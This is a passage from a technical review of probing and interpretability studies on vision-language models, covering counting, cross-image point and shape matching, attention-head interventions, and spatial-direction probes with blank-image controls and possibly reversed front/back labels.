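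| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.7% | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3% | +4.8 | +1.6 | +4.8 |

Only InternVL2-1B benefits much from the probe's selection. Asking again about every image does at least as well as asking only about predicted errors in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including those with CountBench. In one of these 8, asking about predicted errors gains 15.6 points and asking about every image gains 16.2. On CountBench, the average gains are 6.4 points for predicted errors and 6.9 for every image. Using the probe does save computation, and it avoids telling the model that some of its correct answers are wrong.

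The second answers also show how little of the readable count reaches the output. After a rejected answer, eight of the nine possible numbers remain, so a random choice among them would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the errors that the probe found, so its improvement requires only a probe that detects errors, not access to a hidden correct count. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61%, clearly more than chance, but a model whose mistakes are mostly off by one can often correct them by trying a neighbouring number.

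## Matching points and shapes across two images

Fu and colleagues found some of their widest gaps between encoder readouts and full models on matching tasks, which require the model to compare two images. Two later studies disagree about the reason. Both studies use one reference point and four lettered options, so guessing gives 25%. For example, the reference point, marked "REF", might be on the pedal of a bicycle, and the options on a different bicycle in the second image.

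Open VLMs encode each image separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model. Zhaoning Zhang confirmed the separate encoding for Qwen3-VL-8B by altering the first image and finding that the encoder's output for the second did not change. In the language model, either the second image's tokens receive information about the first through attention, or a later position receives information from both.

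### The case for names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Haz Sameen Shahgir and colleagues propose that VLMs avoid this comparison by translating what they see into words. A model that recognises the marked point as a pedal can search the second image for a pedal. The joint between two tubes of the bicycle frame has no common name, so the model has to use a rough or invented description. If this is right, the gap between readout and answer should be wider for things without names.

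They tested this on SPair-71k, a collection of photographs with matching points marked on 18 kinds of objects and animals. They sorted the points by hand, which gave 11,362 questions about points with names and 11,792 about points without. To control the images more closely, they also drew ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and nameless random curves called "squiggles". For a third test, they used one image generator to make pictures of celebrities whom the model could identify and of invented people.

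Their readout compares the visual tokens in a square of 30×30 pixels around each point. A square can overlap several tokens, so they use a measure called MaxSim:

MaxSim(R, O) = Σ max sim(r, o)

For each token r of the reference R, MaxSim takes the similarity to the closest token o of the option O, then sums these similarities. The readout's answer is the option with the highest total. Like Fu and colleagues' readout for matching, MaxSim is untrained but privileged.

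Each cell below gives the percent accuracy of the model's direct answers, its answers after written step-by-step reasoning, and the readout at the best layer, in that order.

| Task and model | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Object parts, Qwen3-VL-2B | 36.6 / 57.4 / 68.7 | 32.4 / 42.2 / 60.2 |
| Object parts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8 / 65.3 / 68.6 | 40.3 / 47.9 / 61.6 |
| Object parts, InternVL3.5-8B | 34.3 / 46.7 / 56.7 | 28.2 / 34.4 / 51.1 |
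| Shapes, Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.1 / 97.3 / 100 | 29.0 / 27.3 / 74.2 |
| Shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7 / 99.9 / 100 | 57.1 / 37.7 / 86.1 |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1 / 59.2 / 97.2 | 41.1 / 37.4 / 70.8 |

The models do better in every row when the items have names. On object parts, written reasoning helps more when the parts have names, because the models can write down what each point is and then match the words. The largest gain is on common shapes, where Qwen3-VL-2B rises from 54.1% to 97.3%. Written reasoning can lower scores on squiggles, where Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 57.1% to 37.7%. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B picks the wrong squiggle because of a supposed "roof-like" structure that its written reasoning describes.

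Shahgir and colleagues calculate the gap by subtracting the better of a model's two scores, for direct answers and for answers after written reasoning, from the readout's score. When only direct answers are counted, the gap is often about the same with and without names. Qwen3-VL-2B falls 45.9 points short of the readout on common shapes and 45.2 on squiggles, and InternVL3.5-8B falls 22.4 points short on named object parts and 22.9 on nameless ones. Qwen3-VL-8B does fit the hypothesis, with a gap of 0.3 points on common shapes and 29.0 on squiggles. Names clearly help a model that reasons in writing, but the lack of names explains the failures of direct answers less consistently. The readouts also do worse without names, by 26 points for the faces, so some of the nameless items were harder to tell apart.

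The logit lens offers a view of the naming itself. At a visual token on a star in Gemma-3-12B, it shows unrelated words up to about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and around layer 34 "star". A token on a squiggle yields "legs". To measure this over many images, Shahgir and colleagues collect the top words for all the tokens of two shapes, as sets A and B, and compute

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

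which is 0 if the lens gives both shapes the same words and 1 if they share none. Common shapes are further apart than squiggles on this measure, and celebrities are further apart than invented people.

### Teaching names, and teaching comparison

If missing names cause the failures, teaching models names for the squiggles should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two models to name a set of squiggles. The training used single images with at most two shapes and questions such as what a shape is called, with no practice in comparing two images. Afterwards, the models answered the matching questions directly.

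| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as 0QK2Z2 | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as Mary | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of ordinary objects, such as anchor | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Even meaningless names greatly raise accuracy. But a model has to tell squiggles apart to name them, so training it to do so may make the visual tokens more distinct as well as attach words to them. The readout did improve after this training. The trained Qwen model matches names in its written reasoning ("brick" with "brick"), but the accuracies in the table come from direct answers, which include no written reasoning.

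Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,000 matching questions about squiggles, and its accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. Its accuracy also rose from 28.6% to 90.5% on mazes, which it had never been trained on and had no names for. On the most complex squiggles, it reached only 61.4%. The researchers conclude that VLMs can learn to compare shapes directly, without names, but that ordinary training leads them to rely on words instead.

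Work on photographs supports the same conclusion but has another possible explanation. In the benchmark *SOCO*, Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) ask models to find the same object part either from a mark in another image or from a description, such as the centre of a bus's front left wheel. They ask each question four times with the answer letters rearranged and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. All the VLMs did better with the description. The best one found 54.0% of the parts from a description and 34.2% from a marked image. When it got both, it found 30.8%, although it could have ignored the marked image. The second image therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty, whether or not the model has words for the part. Comparing DINOv2 vectors at the given points, with no further training, gave the right answer 81.0% of the time.

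*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, including closed ones, could tell if one image in a pair was a rotated version of the other. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of the rotated photographs, 84.8% of the rotated sketches and 70.2% of the rotated characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Familiarity alone does not seem to explain this decline, because the same model recognised only 53.4% of rotated printed English letters, which all have names. Gemini-2.5-Pro, by contrast, did better on the English letters (78.6%) than on the mixed scripts (55.1%).

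### A readout without privileges

Zhang objects to the privileged readout. In the squiggle task of *Seen but Unsaid*, both images contain the same four shapes in different positions, so the reference and its match consist of identical pixels. A program could find the match by comparing the raw pixels at the marked places, without understanding shape. Consistent with this, the privileged readouts scored between 93% and 100%, and were already near this level at the encoder's output. These scores show only that the two images contain the same shape, which the researcher knew beforehand, not what the language model has worked out.

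A fairer comparison changes both sides of the readout gap. On one side, Zhang replaces the privileged readout with an input-matched probe at the answer position, which can succeed only if the language model has already found the points, compared them and brought the result there. On the other side, Zhang calibrates the model's answers. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to letter k, the calibrated score for letter c is

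s_c = b_c + Σ w_ck log p_k

where the sum runs over the four letters and Zhang fits the constants b and w on separate questions. Besides a standing preference for one letter, this can correct a regular confusion between two.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), a study of text-only models, shows why the second step matters. A probe on Qwen3.5-9B beat the usual scoring method, which compares the probabilities of whole answer strings, by 48.8 points. But the model's own scores for the answer labels at the same position beat that method by 23.7 points, so about half of the apparent gap came from how the researchers had scored the output.

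With both corrections, Qwen3-VL-8B still trails the probe, answering 41% of the squiggle questions correctly while the probe gets 64%. Calibration narrows the gap only slightly, to 21.3 points (95% interval 17.9 to 24.6). In Qwen3-VL-2B the probe leads by 6.0 points, but it gets only 36%, so little of the comparison reaches the answer position in the smaller model. The privileged readout of Shahgir and colleagues had suggested a gap of 45 points in Qwen3-VL-2B.

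Zhang argues that a probe's need for its own weights does not guarantee a gap, because the same type of probe, fitted in the same way, shows no clear advantage on photographs, as the figures below show.

### Whether names explain the remaining gap

For common shapes, the probe is 19.0 points more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated answers, a gap almost as large as the one for squiggles. Before calibration, the gaps for the two kinds of shape differ by only 1.8 points in this model and 2.8 points in the 2-billion-parameter version. Both the answers and the probe are more accurate when shapes have names. Zhang concludes that nameability does not explain the gap.

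The model could even have matched the common shapes by name. Zhang tested the steps separately and found that Qwen3-VL-8B always picked the right letter when told a shape's name. Given how accurately it named the reference shape, it should have been able to answer about 82% of the full questions correctly. It answered 63%, so being able to name a shape did not ensure that the model used the name.

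This evidence covers two sizes of one model, and Zhang's figures suggest that other models behave differently. InternVL3.5-8B answers 92.6% of the questions about common shapes correctly, so its gap there is at most 7.4 points, compared with at least 15 on squiggles. Qwen3-VL-32B is also near-perfect on common shapes. The format of the question matters too, since Qwen3-VL-8B got 99.7% of the common shapes right in Shahgir and colleagues' set-up but 68.6% in Zhang's. A gap can occur with shapes that have no names, but in some models having a name may well remove it.

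### Squiggles and photographs fail at different stages

Zhang next applied the same measurements to photographs. HPatches questions require matching a physical point across two views of one scene, and SPair-71k questions require matching a part across two different objects. Each cell below gives the scores of the calibrated answers and the answer-position probe, followed by the number of points by which a privileged readout at the marked places beats that probe.

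| Model | Same point in two views | Same part of different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.8% / 80.4% / +5.8 | 46.0% / 43.3% / +16.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.6% / 54.2% / +37.0 | 36.9% / 31.0% / +25.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.1% / 60.1% / +18.1 | 40.4% / 35.1% / +14.3 |

At the answer position, the probe recovers little or no information that is missing from the output. For object parts, it does slightly worse than the calibrated answers in all three models. The visual tokens contain more information than either the answer position or the output. Liu and colleagues had found the same for the values in the attention formula. Zhang therefore distinguishes two failures. With squiggles, the model compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but the output does not reflect it. With object parts, the visual tokens contain the match, but it does not reach the answer position.

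In the second case, some information about the match arrives, at least in Qwen3-VL-8B, so "does not reach" is a little too strong. Zhang describes the results for object parts as near chance, but the probe scores between 31% and 43%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score falls to at most 31.5% when grey replaces both images.

On photographs, the privileged readout may also owe part of its score to the positions of the points rather than the content of the images. When Zhang replaced everything except the drawn markers with grey, the readout lost only 6 to 16 points in five of the six combinations of model and task, and 2.4 points (from 80.4% to 78.0%) in the sixth. The grey images showed little except the markers' positions, and matching points often lie in similar places, such as the front wheels of two cars photographed from the same side. Zhang therefore used images without markers for the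 figures in the table, but the visual tokens still encode position. A baseline that guesses from coordinates alone would show how much of the readout's lead comes from the content of the images.

For the squiggles, Zhang also checked whether the model's output depends on the answer that the probe reads. Removing the probe's directions from the hidden state, or amplifying them two- or fourfold, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than random edits did. However, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers are hard to change at that layer, so this test could have missed a modest effect. Even when Zhang pushed the state strongly towards a particular letter, the answer switched to that letter on only 2.8% of the squiggle questions, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes.

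### The heads that compare the images

Since the comparison has to pass through attention, Zhang could search for it by ranking heads by how strongly the tokens of each squiggle in the second image attend to the copy of that squiggle in the first. This yielded 32 heads in layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 heads in layers 3 to 23 of InternVL3.5-8B.

Blocking these cross-image heads' attention from the second image to the first can test whether the answers depend on them, but it also makes the heads pass unusual outputs to the next layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking pushed the lengths of the hidden states outside their normal range for 49% of the squiggle items. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points overall but by only 3.1 points on the items that stayed within the range, so much of the drop could have come from the abnormal states.

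Zhang therefore used two interventions that preserve the attention mass, the total attention a token gives to the first image. One spreads this total evenly over the image, and the other shuffles the attention weights among the image's tokens. If a token gives 20% of its attention to 300 tokens of the first image, mostly to the marked shape, the even version gives each of the 300 about 0.07%. The total attention to the first image is unchanged, but it is no longer concentrated on the marked shape. The control column gives the largest drop from any intervention, including blocking, on any of 13 other sets of heads.

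| Model and task | Accuracy before | Drop, evenly spread | Drop, shuffled | Largest drop, control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 41.2% | 17.2 | 18.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, two views | 76.2% | 32.2 | 31.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, object parts | 46.6% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, squiggles | 48.6% | 20.2 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, two views | 53.6% | 16.8 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
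| InternVL3.5-8B, object parts | 34.8% | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Over 94% of the squiggle items now stayed in the normal range, and the drops on those items were about the same. This is good evidence that the heads carry the comparison. With the attention spread evenly, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 24.0% of squiggle items right, no better than guessing, so nearly all of its success on them had depended on these heads. This qualifies the claim that the output does not use the result for squiggles, since it uses part of the comparison but not all that the probe can read.

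For object parts, the interventions make almost no difference, so the models' 35% to 47% accuracy on those questions depends little on these heads.

The attention patterns suggest why. In one squiggle example, the tokens of the correct option give 53% of their attention to the first image to the marked shape, while those of a wrong option give 6% to the marked shape and 55% to their own copy. In photographs, the wrong options attend mostly to the "REF" marker too. Zhang measures the selectivity of the heads with the ratio

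ρ = m(correct option) / average m(wrong options)

where m is the attention that an option's tokens give to the reference. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ρ is 10.4 for squiggles, 1.9 for two views of a scene and 1.3 for object parts. For InternVL3.5-8B the figures are 2.9, 1.3 and 1.1.

The marker itself attracts attention. When Zhang drew identical, unlabeled markers on the first image at the points corresponding to the wrong options, attention from each of those options' tokens shifted to its matching point. In one example, the share of attention on the matching point rose from 0.1% to 36%. The model has to process the first image before the options, so a visible marker may narrow the search, with visual similarity deciding among the marked points. Sharpening the heads' attention did not improve accuracy on photographs, which suggests that the similarity they compute for object parts is too weak.

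Where a head attends does not determine what information it passes on. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* for a simpler task, finding the relevant image among several. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention of a single head picks the right one of ten images 83.2% of the time. They ranked heads by attention and, separately, by whether a trained readout could identify the image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model, and blocking these shared heads had the largest effect. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes another small set of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that follow the region the model is describing. Redirecting their attention changes the description. Zhang's heads differ from both groups because they relate a region of one image to a region of another.

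### Training the comparison

If weak similarity limits the matching of object parts, training the heads to compute a better one should help. Zhang used LoRA to adjust only the queries and keys of the 32 heads, about 0.02% of the parameters of Qwen3-VL-8B. After training on 2,000 questions from SPair-71k, accuracy on new questions rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Other versions trained different parts of the model on the same questions:

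| Trained part of Qwen3-VL-8B | Added parameters | Object parts | Two views | Squiggles | Common shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.0% | 78.2% | 41.4% | 68.6% |
| Queries and keys, 32 cross-image heads | 1.68 million | 71.2% | 93.4% | 55.1% | 83.3% |
| Queries and keys, 32 random heads in the same layers | 1.69 million | 67.7% | 89.9% | 45.1% | 70.1% |
| Values, 32 cross-image heads | 1.65 million | 74.7% | 92.5% | 48.8% | 78.5% |
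| All attention weights, all layers | 1.92 million | 79.2% | 95.3% | 40.2% | 80.6% |

Training random heads in the same layers achieves 24.7 of the 28.2 points gained on object parts, so almost any heads in those layers would have produced most of the gain. This sharply limits the claim about location. The chosen heads add 3.6 points (95% interval 2.0 to 5.2). Heads from any layer that send a similar amount of attention to the first image do no better than random ones, so the advantage does not come simply from more access to that image. In InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy rises from 35.4% to 60.5%, and the advantage over random heads is 2.1 points. Zhang reports that this misses the 3-point threshold set in advance.

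On the two shape tasks, which were not part of the training, the chosen heads of Qwen3-VL-8B outperform random ones by a larger margin, 10 and 13 points. But InternVL3.5-8B got worse at both tasks after the same training, falling from 52.6% to 36.6% on squiggles and from 92.6% to 77.6% on common shapes. Training its heads to match object parts apparently made them worse at matching exact copies.

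Training all layers, with only slightly more parameters, gives the best result at 79.2%. To test whether this less restricted training also works through the cross-image heads, Zhang copied their attention patterns from the fully trained model into the original one. This alone recovered 35% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 47% and 51% in two repetitions of the training. In InternVL3.5-8B it recovered 21% to 30%. Copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%. When Zhang restored the heads' original attention patterns in the fully trained Qwen model, it lost only 13% to 17% of its gain, so the training also improves matching in other ways.

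Most of the copied improvement came from changes in the heads' inputs rather than in their weights. When the heads kept their original query and key weights but received the inputs they get in the fully trained model, they recovered 83% as much as the complete copy. This may also explain why training random heads works so well. Training random heads changes the states that later layers receive, and afterward the cross-image heads were more selective, although less so than when they were trained directly.

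In *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to move the comparison earlier, into the vision encoder. They added layers that let each image's tokens attend to the previous image, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to estimate distances and areas from red dots spread over several screenshots. The average error fell from 0.0115 to 0.0072 on a normalised scale. A control model with the same extra layers but no access to the previous image reached 0.0077, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from the added layers and the training recipe, and the rest from letting the encoder compare the images.

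## Spatial direction: when a readable answer does not come from the image

A lamp is usually above a rug, so the wording of a question about which is higher partly reveals the answer. A probe that finds "above" at the answer position may therefore be detecting information from the question rather than the image. Left and right pose less of a problem because few objects have a usual side. The left-right distinction also provides the best evidence that VLMs use a readable code for direction.

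### A position code at the object's name

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced how a model answers questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They used activation patching, with a photograph as the receiver, its mirror image as the donor and the same question for both. They scored the effect as

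belief shift = (P_original − P_patched) / (P_original − P_mirrored)

where each P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that the model answered as it does for the mirror image. Replacing the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers, which faded with depth. Replacing the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Replacing only the names of the objects ("dog", "cat") changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. The location apparently moves from the visual tokens to the objects' names, and later layers work out the answer from there. Since both runs had the same question, only the image can explain the change.

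To isolate the code for location, Kang and colleagues pasted computer-rendered objects onto random backgrounds at the 16 positions of a 4×4 grid. If h(o, i, j) is the state at the name of object o when the object is at position (i, j), and h̄(o) is the average over all 16 positions, the code for that position is

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [h(o, i, j) − h̄(o)]

where N is the number of objects. The subtraction removes whatever the name itself contributes. In the models' middle layers, the 16 codes form a rough grid when projected onto a plane, although in some models the horizontal and vertical directions overlap considerably.

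They then steered 11 models on real photographs by adding the code for one position at an object's name and subtracting the code for the mirrored position. This reversed the model's preference between the two answers in about 64% of cases (the median over models), compared with 29.5% for random directions. The codes can therefore control the answer, but the intervention is crude because they scaled each code to five times the length of the state it modifies. The mirror-image test is better evidence that models rely on this information in normal operation, because it inserts only states that the model produced.

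When a model errs, the code is often wrong too. In LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, the positions read from the objects' names contradicted the true arrangement more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Inserting the correct codes at the first layer raised LLaVA's accuracy on artificial images by 13.4%. So at least some left-right errors arise because the language model uses a wrong location, rather than because it fails to use a correct one.

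Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, built similar directions for ten models and tested whether they could still steer answers about which quarter of the picture contains an object when the image was grey. With the real image, steering moved about 16% more answers to the chosen quarter than random directions did, both in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. With a grey image, the difference shrank to about 4 points or less, though this test used only 20 images per quarter. Wang and Xu conclude that the direction is visual. The test supports this less directly than it seems, because they computed the direction from real images and used the grey image only when steering. Kang and colleagues' method of moving an object while keeping the question fixed is the stronger safeguard.

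Steering also worked much better horizontally than vertically. In a two-option version where the model answers immediately, the effect was 21 points for left/right and 6 for above/below in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In LLaVA-OneVision, it was 17 and −1 points.

### Three directions in one model

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked whether a direction that a probe can read and steering can amplify comes from the image. They used questions from *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) about where one object is relative to another in photographs of indoor scenes. The benchmark computes the correct answers from 3D coordinates. Liao and colleagues selected 1,047 questions whose answer lies on a single axis and offered the two opposite directions as options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

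The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the probe was linear and input-matched. The blank-image test replaced each photograph with a grey image of the same size.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 518 | 376 | 153 |
| Probe, best layer | 84.9% | 94.1% | 77.2% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| Model's answers, real image | 82.4% | 58.5% | 31.4% |
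| Model's answers, grey image | 49.4% | 59.6% | 45.1% |

On left/right, the model does nearly as well as the probe, and its accuracy falls to chance without the image. The other two axes have large readout gaps, of 36 and 46 points, but without the image the model does no worse on above/below and better on front/back. Without these no-image results in the last row, the model would appear to have information about both axes that it fails to use.

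The shuffled-label control understates how well a probe can do on above/below questions without any information. The correct answer is "below" in 69% of these questions, so always choosing "below" would score six points more than the control. The probe still beats this baseline easily, but its lead is 25 points, compared with 31 over the control.

### A gain that does not need the image

Before blanking the image, Liao and colleagues tried to recover the apparently unused knowledge about above and below. From layers around the probe's peak, they picked the 64 neurons whose activity best separated the two answers. For each question, they combined these neurons' activity into a single number, multiplied it by a strength γ and added that much of the decoded direction to the model's state. This strengthens whichever answer the model already leans towards, whereas ordinary steering pushes the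 model the same way on every question. The method requires no further training, but finding the neurons and the direction requires labelled examples.

At γ = 2, accuracy on above/below rose about 21 points, from 58.5% to 79%, while accuracy on left/right stayed almost the same. But the same procedure raised accuracy by 19 points with a grey image, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the question rather than from hidden visual knowledge. Applying the procedure in early layers had no effect.

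The paper is inconsistent about how Liao and colleagues chose γ. The main text mentions separate validation questions, while the appendix describes a search on the test questions. Searching on the test questions could inflate both gains, but it would hardly explain why they are so similar.

Liao and colleagues attribute the result to the model's tendency to answer "above" whatever the image shows. They infer that, with the real image, the model correctly answers about 99% of the questions whose answer is "above" but only 40% of those whose answer is "below", answering "above" to the other 60%.

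A default answer of "above" can't alone explain the results with a grey image. A model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on "above" and "below" questions) of 50%, but this model's is 70.3%. Combined with its overall accuracy of 59.6%, that implies it gets about 98% of the "above" questions and 42% of the "below" questions right without any information from the image. The model must be using the wording to identify questions whose answer is likely to be "below", presumably because they name objects with a usual height.

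The gain in accuracy supports the same conclusion. Most of the correct answers are "below", so strengthening a default to "above" would have lowered accuracy. The procedure more likely strengthened what the objects' names suggest and so weakened the default. Either way, the source is a language prior, but one based on the objects' names is more informative than a fixed preference for one word.

### Other ways to remove the image

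A grey rectangle is an unusual input, so a model might behave oddly on it for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Liao and colleagues therefore also tried black images, random noise, photographs with scrambled patches, and mismatched photographs. Each mismatched photograph came from another question about the same axis, so the model received an ordinary picture that didn't fit the question. The table gives balanced accuracy.

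| Image | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photograph | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Grey | 50.7% | 70.3% | 46.3% |
| Mismatched photograph | 50.7% | 68.6% | 45.7% |
| Scrambled patches | 54.1% | 60.5% | 48.9% |

The mismatched photographs give almost the same results as the grey images, so the grey-image results can't be explained by the input being unusual. Scrambling is an exception because it lowers the above/below score by nine points, although Liao and colleagues count that result as unchanged. A scrambled picture may disturb the model in a way that a plain one does not.

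Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the answers are the same. To show that the image has no influence on the above/below answers, one would have to compare them question by question.

### Reversed answers or reversed labels

The model answers front/back questions correctly 31.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the image, its accuracy rises to near 50%, so something in the image causes the errors. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model perceives depth but reports it the wrong way round. When they add the direction for "front", the model becomes more likely to answer "back".

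Another possible explanation is that the labels use "front" differently from ordinary English. In a worked example for a related task, Li and colleagues compute directions from a viewer's position, with "front" meaning straight ahead. By that rule, a chair farther from the camera than a table is in "front" of the table, though most English speakers would say it is behind. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) explains that English speakers reverse their own front–back axis when applying it to another object, while Hausa speakers keep it as it is. If the labels for the camera questions follow the straight-ahead rule, a model that judges depth well and uses ordinary English will score below 50%, and the better it judges depth, the lower it will score.

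Reversed labels would also explain the other findings. A probe learns from the labels, so reversing them changes the model's score but not the probe's accuracy. A direction computed from reversed labels would steer the model the wrong way. The model should also do well on benchmarks with conventional labels, and it does. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% on front/behind questions about objects on a table, in the What'sUp benchmark, and 72.8% on which of two objects is closer to the camera, in 3DSRBench. With mismatched photographs, both scores fell to about 49%.

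The results of attempts at correction are also consistent with this. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the internal state by about half a turn raised front/back accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1% without any training, slightly below the 78.6% that swapping the two answers would have given.

Liao and colleagues also suspect a clash of conventions, but they attribute it to what the model has learned. Their main evidence against a wording problem is that accuracy stayed low, at 32.7%, when they replaced "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther". This rules out reversed labels only if they translated the labels correctly. If the original labels were reversed and they assumed that "front" meant "closer", the new questions would have the same reversal. Comparing the labels with the objects' measured distances from the camera would show whether the labels are reversed. Without that comparison, the low scores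 are weak evidence that the models misreport depth.

Models can also misjudge depth by relying on how high objects appear in the picture. Farther objects usually appear higher in a photograph. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that this holds for 80.9% of the depth questions in one benchmark and 60.5% in another, with clear exceptions making up about 10% of each. In the first benchmark, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 60.9% of the questions that fit this pattern and 24% of the exceptions. But a model that relies on height will be right more often than wrong when most photographs fit the pattern, so this shortcut could push the overall score far below 50% only if most images broke the pattern or the labels were reversed.

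### What recurs across fourteen models

Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 13 more models. The table gives balanced accuracy with the real image.

| Model | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 65.8% | 57.5% | 38.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 86% | 89.5% | 30.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88% | 90% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.5% | not given | 52.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.3% | 75.9% | 43% |
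| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8% | 78.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7% | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 75.3% | 66.6% | 37.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8% | 74.5% | 42.2% |
| SpaceOm | 75.6% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| SpaceQwen-3B | 50.2% | 56.2% | 49.9% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4% | 57.4% | 47.8% |

Eleven models answer left/right questions well above chance. SmolVLM, Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen are at chance, although Liao and colleagues name only SmolVLM as an exception. On front/back questions, six models score below 40% and the rest score between 42% and 53%. With only 153 questions, a score of 43% is not clearly different from guessing, so the reversal is well established in about half of the models.

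Within the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, larger models do worse on front/back. Liao and colleagues describe this as an inversion that emerges with scale. If the labels are reversed, the lower scores only mean that larger models judge depth better. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has the best above/below score and nearly the best left/right score, has the lowest front/back score of all.

Liao and colleagues report that above/below answers depend little or not at all on the image in every capable model, although probes still reach 87% to 97% on these questions. If so, Qwen3-VL-8B can answer nearly 95% of them from the words alone, and the benchmark's above/below questions would be a poor test of vision in any model. Models can judge height visually in simple scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 99.5% of What'sUp's on/under questions right with the correct photograph and 47.6% with a mismatched one.

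### The missing test of the probe

Blanking the image shows whether the model's stated answer depends on it. The 94.1% for above/below is the probe's accuracy, not the model's, and Liao and colleagues report it only for hidden states computed from real photographs. They infer that the probe relies on a language prior, which is plausible given how much the words reveal, but they don't show that the probe is as accurate when the image is blank. The hidden state could contain visual information about height that the probe uses and the model doesn't, and the model's answers would still be the same with and without the image.

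Some evidence suggests that such information exists. Kang and colleagues' codes vary with an object's height in the image while the question stays the same, so they must be visual. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using about 43,000 examples from all their tasks. Accuracy on the full set of four-option camera questions rose from 43.4% to 83.6%. The visual tokens evidently contain more about direction than the model reports without fine-tuning, although part of the gain may come from learning what "front" means in the benchmark or where objects usually are.

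Liao and colleagues also applied the probe to the average of the visual tokens, where it did little better than with shuffled labels. They infer that the language model assembles the direction later, at the text positions. This result can't show whether the visual tokens lack the information, because their average doesn't indicate which object the question is about. Chandhok and colleagues' encoder probes had the same limitation. The probe fails in the same way on left/right, even though the model clearly uses the image there.

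The simplest check would be to train and test the probe on grey images. If its accuracy fell to 69%, the same as always answering "below", its earlier success must have depended on the photographs. If its accuracy stayed at 94%, the words alone would be enough for the probe to succeed, but visual information could still be present.

A decisive test needs pairs of images with the same question and opposite correct answers. A probe that uses only the words must give both images the same answer, so it scores 50%. If the probe gets both right and the model gives the same answer twice, the visual information has reached the answer position and the model has not used it. If the probe also scores 50%, it has detected no visual information there. Both images in a pair must also be in the training set or both in the test set. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes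 a probe with this safeguard, trained on 355 pairs of controlled images to detect a hazardous spatial relation on construction sites.

Mirroring provides such pairs for left and right but leaves front and back unchanged, and Liao and colleagues believe photographs cannot provide a clean front/back pair. Chenhao Zhang (2026) avoided this problem in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* by using drawings of two overlapping shapes and making a twin of each drawing with the other shape in front. The effect of the image is how often the model gives the correct answer for the first drawing, minus how often it gives that same answer for the twin. It is 100 points if the answers always follow the image and 0 if the image has no influence on them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.0 points and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3. In a related set of drawings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the lower shape as the closer one 95.6% of the time.

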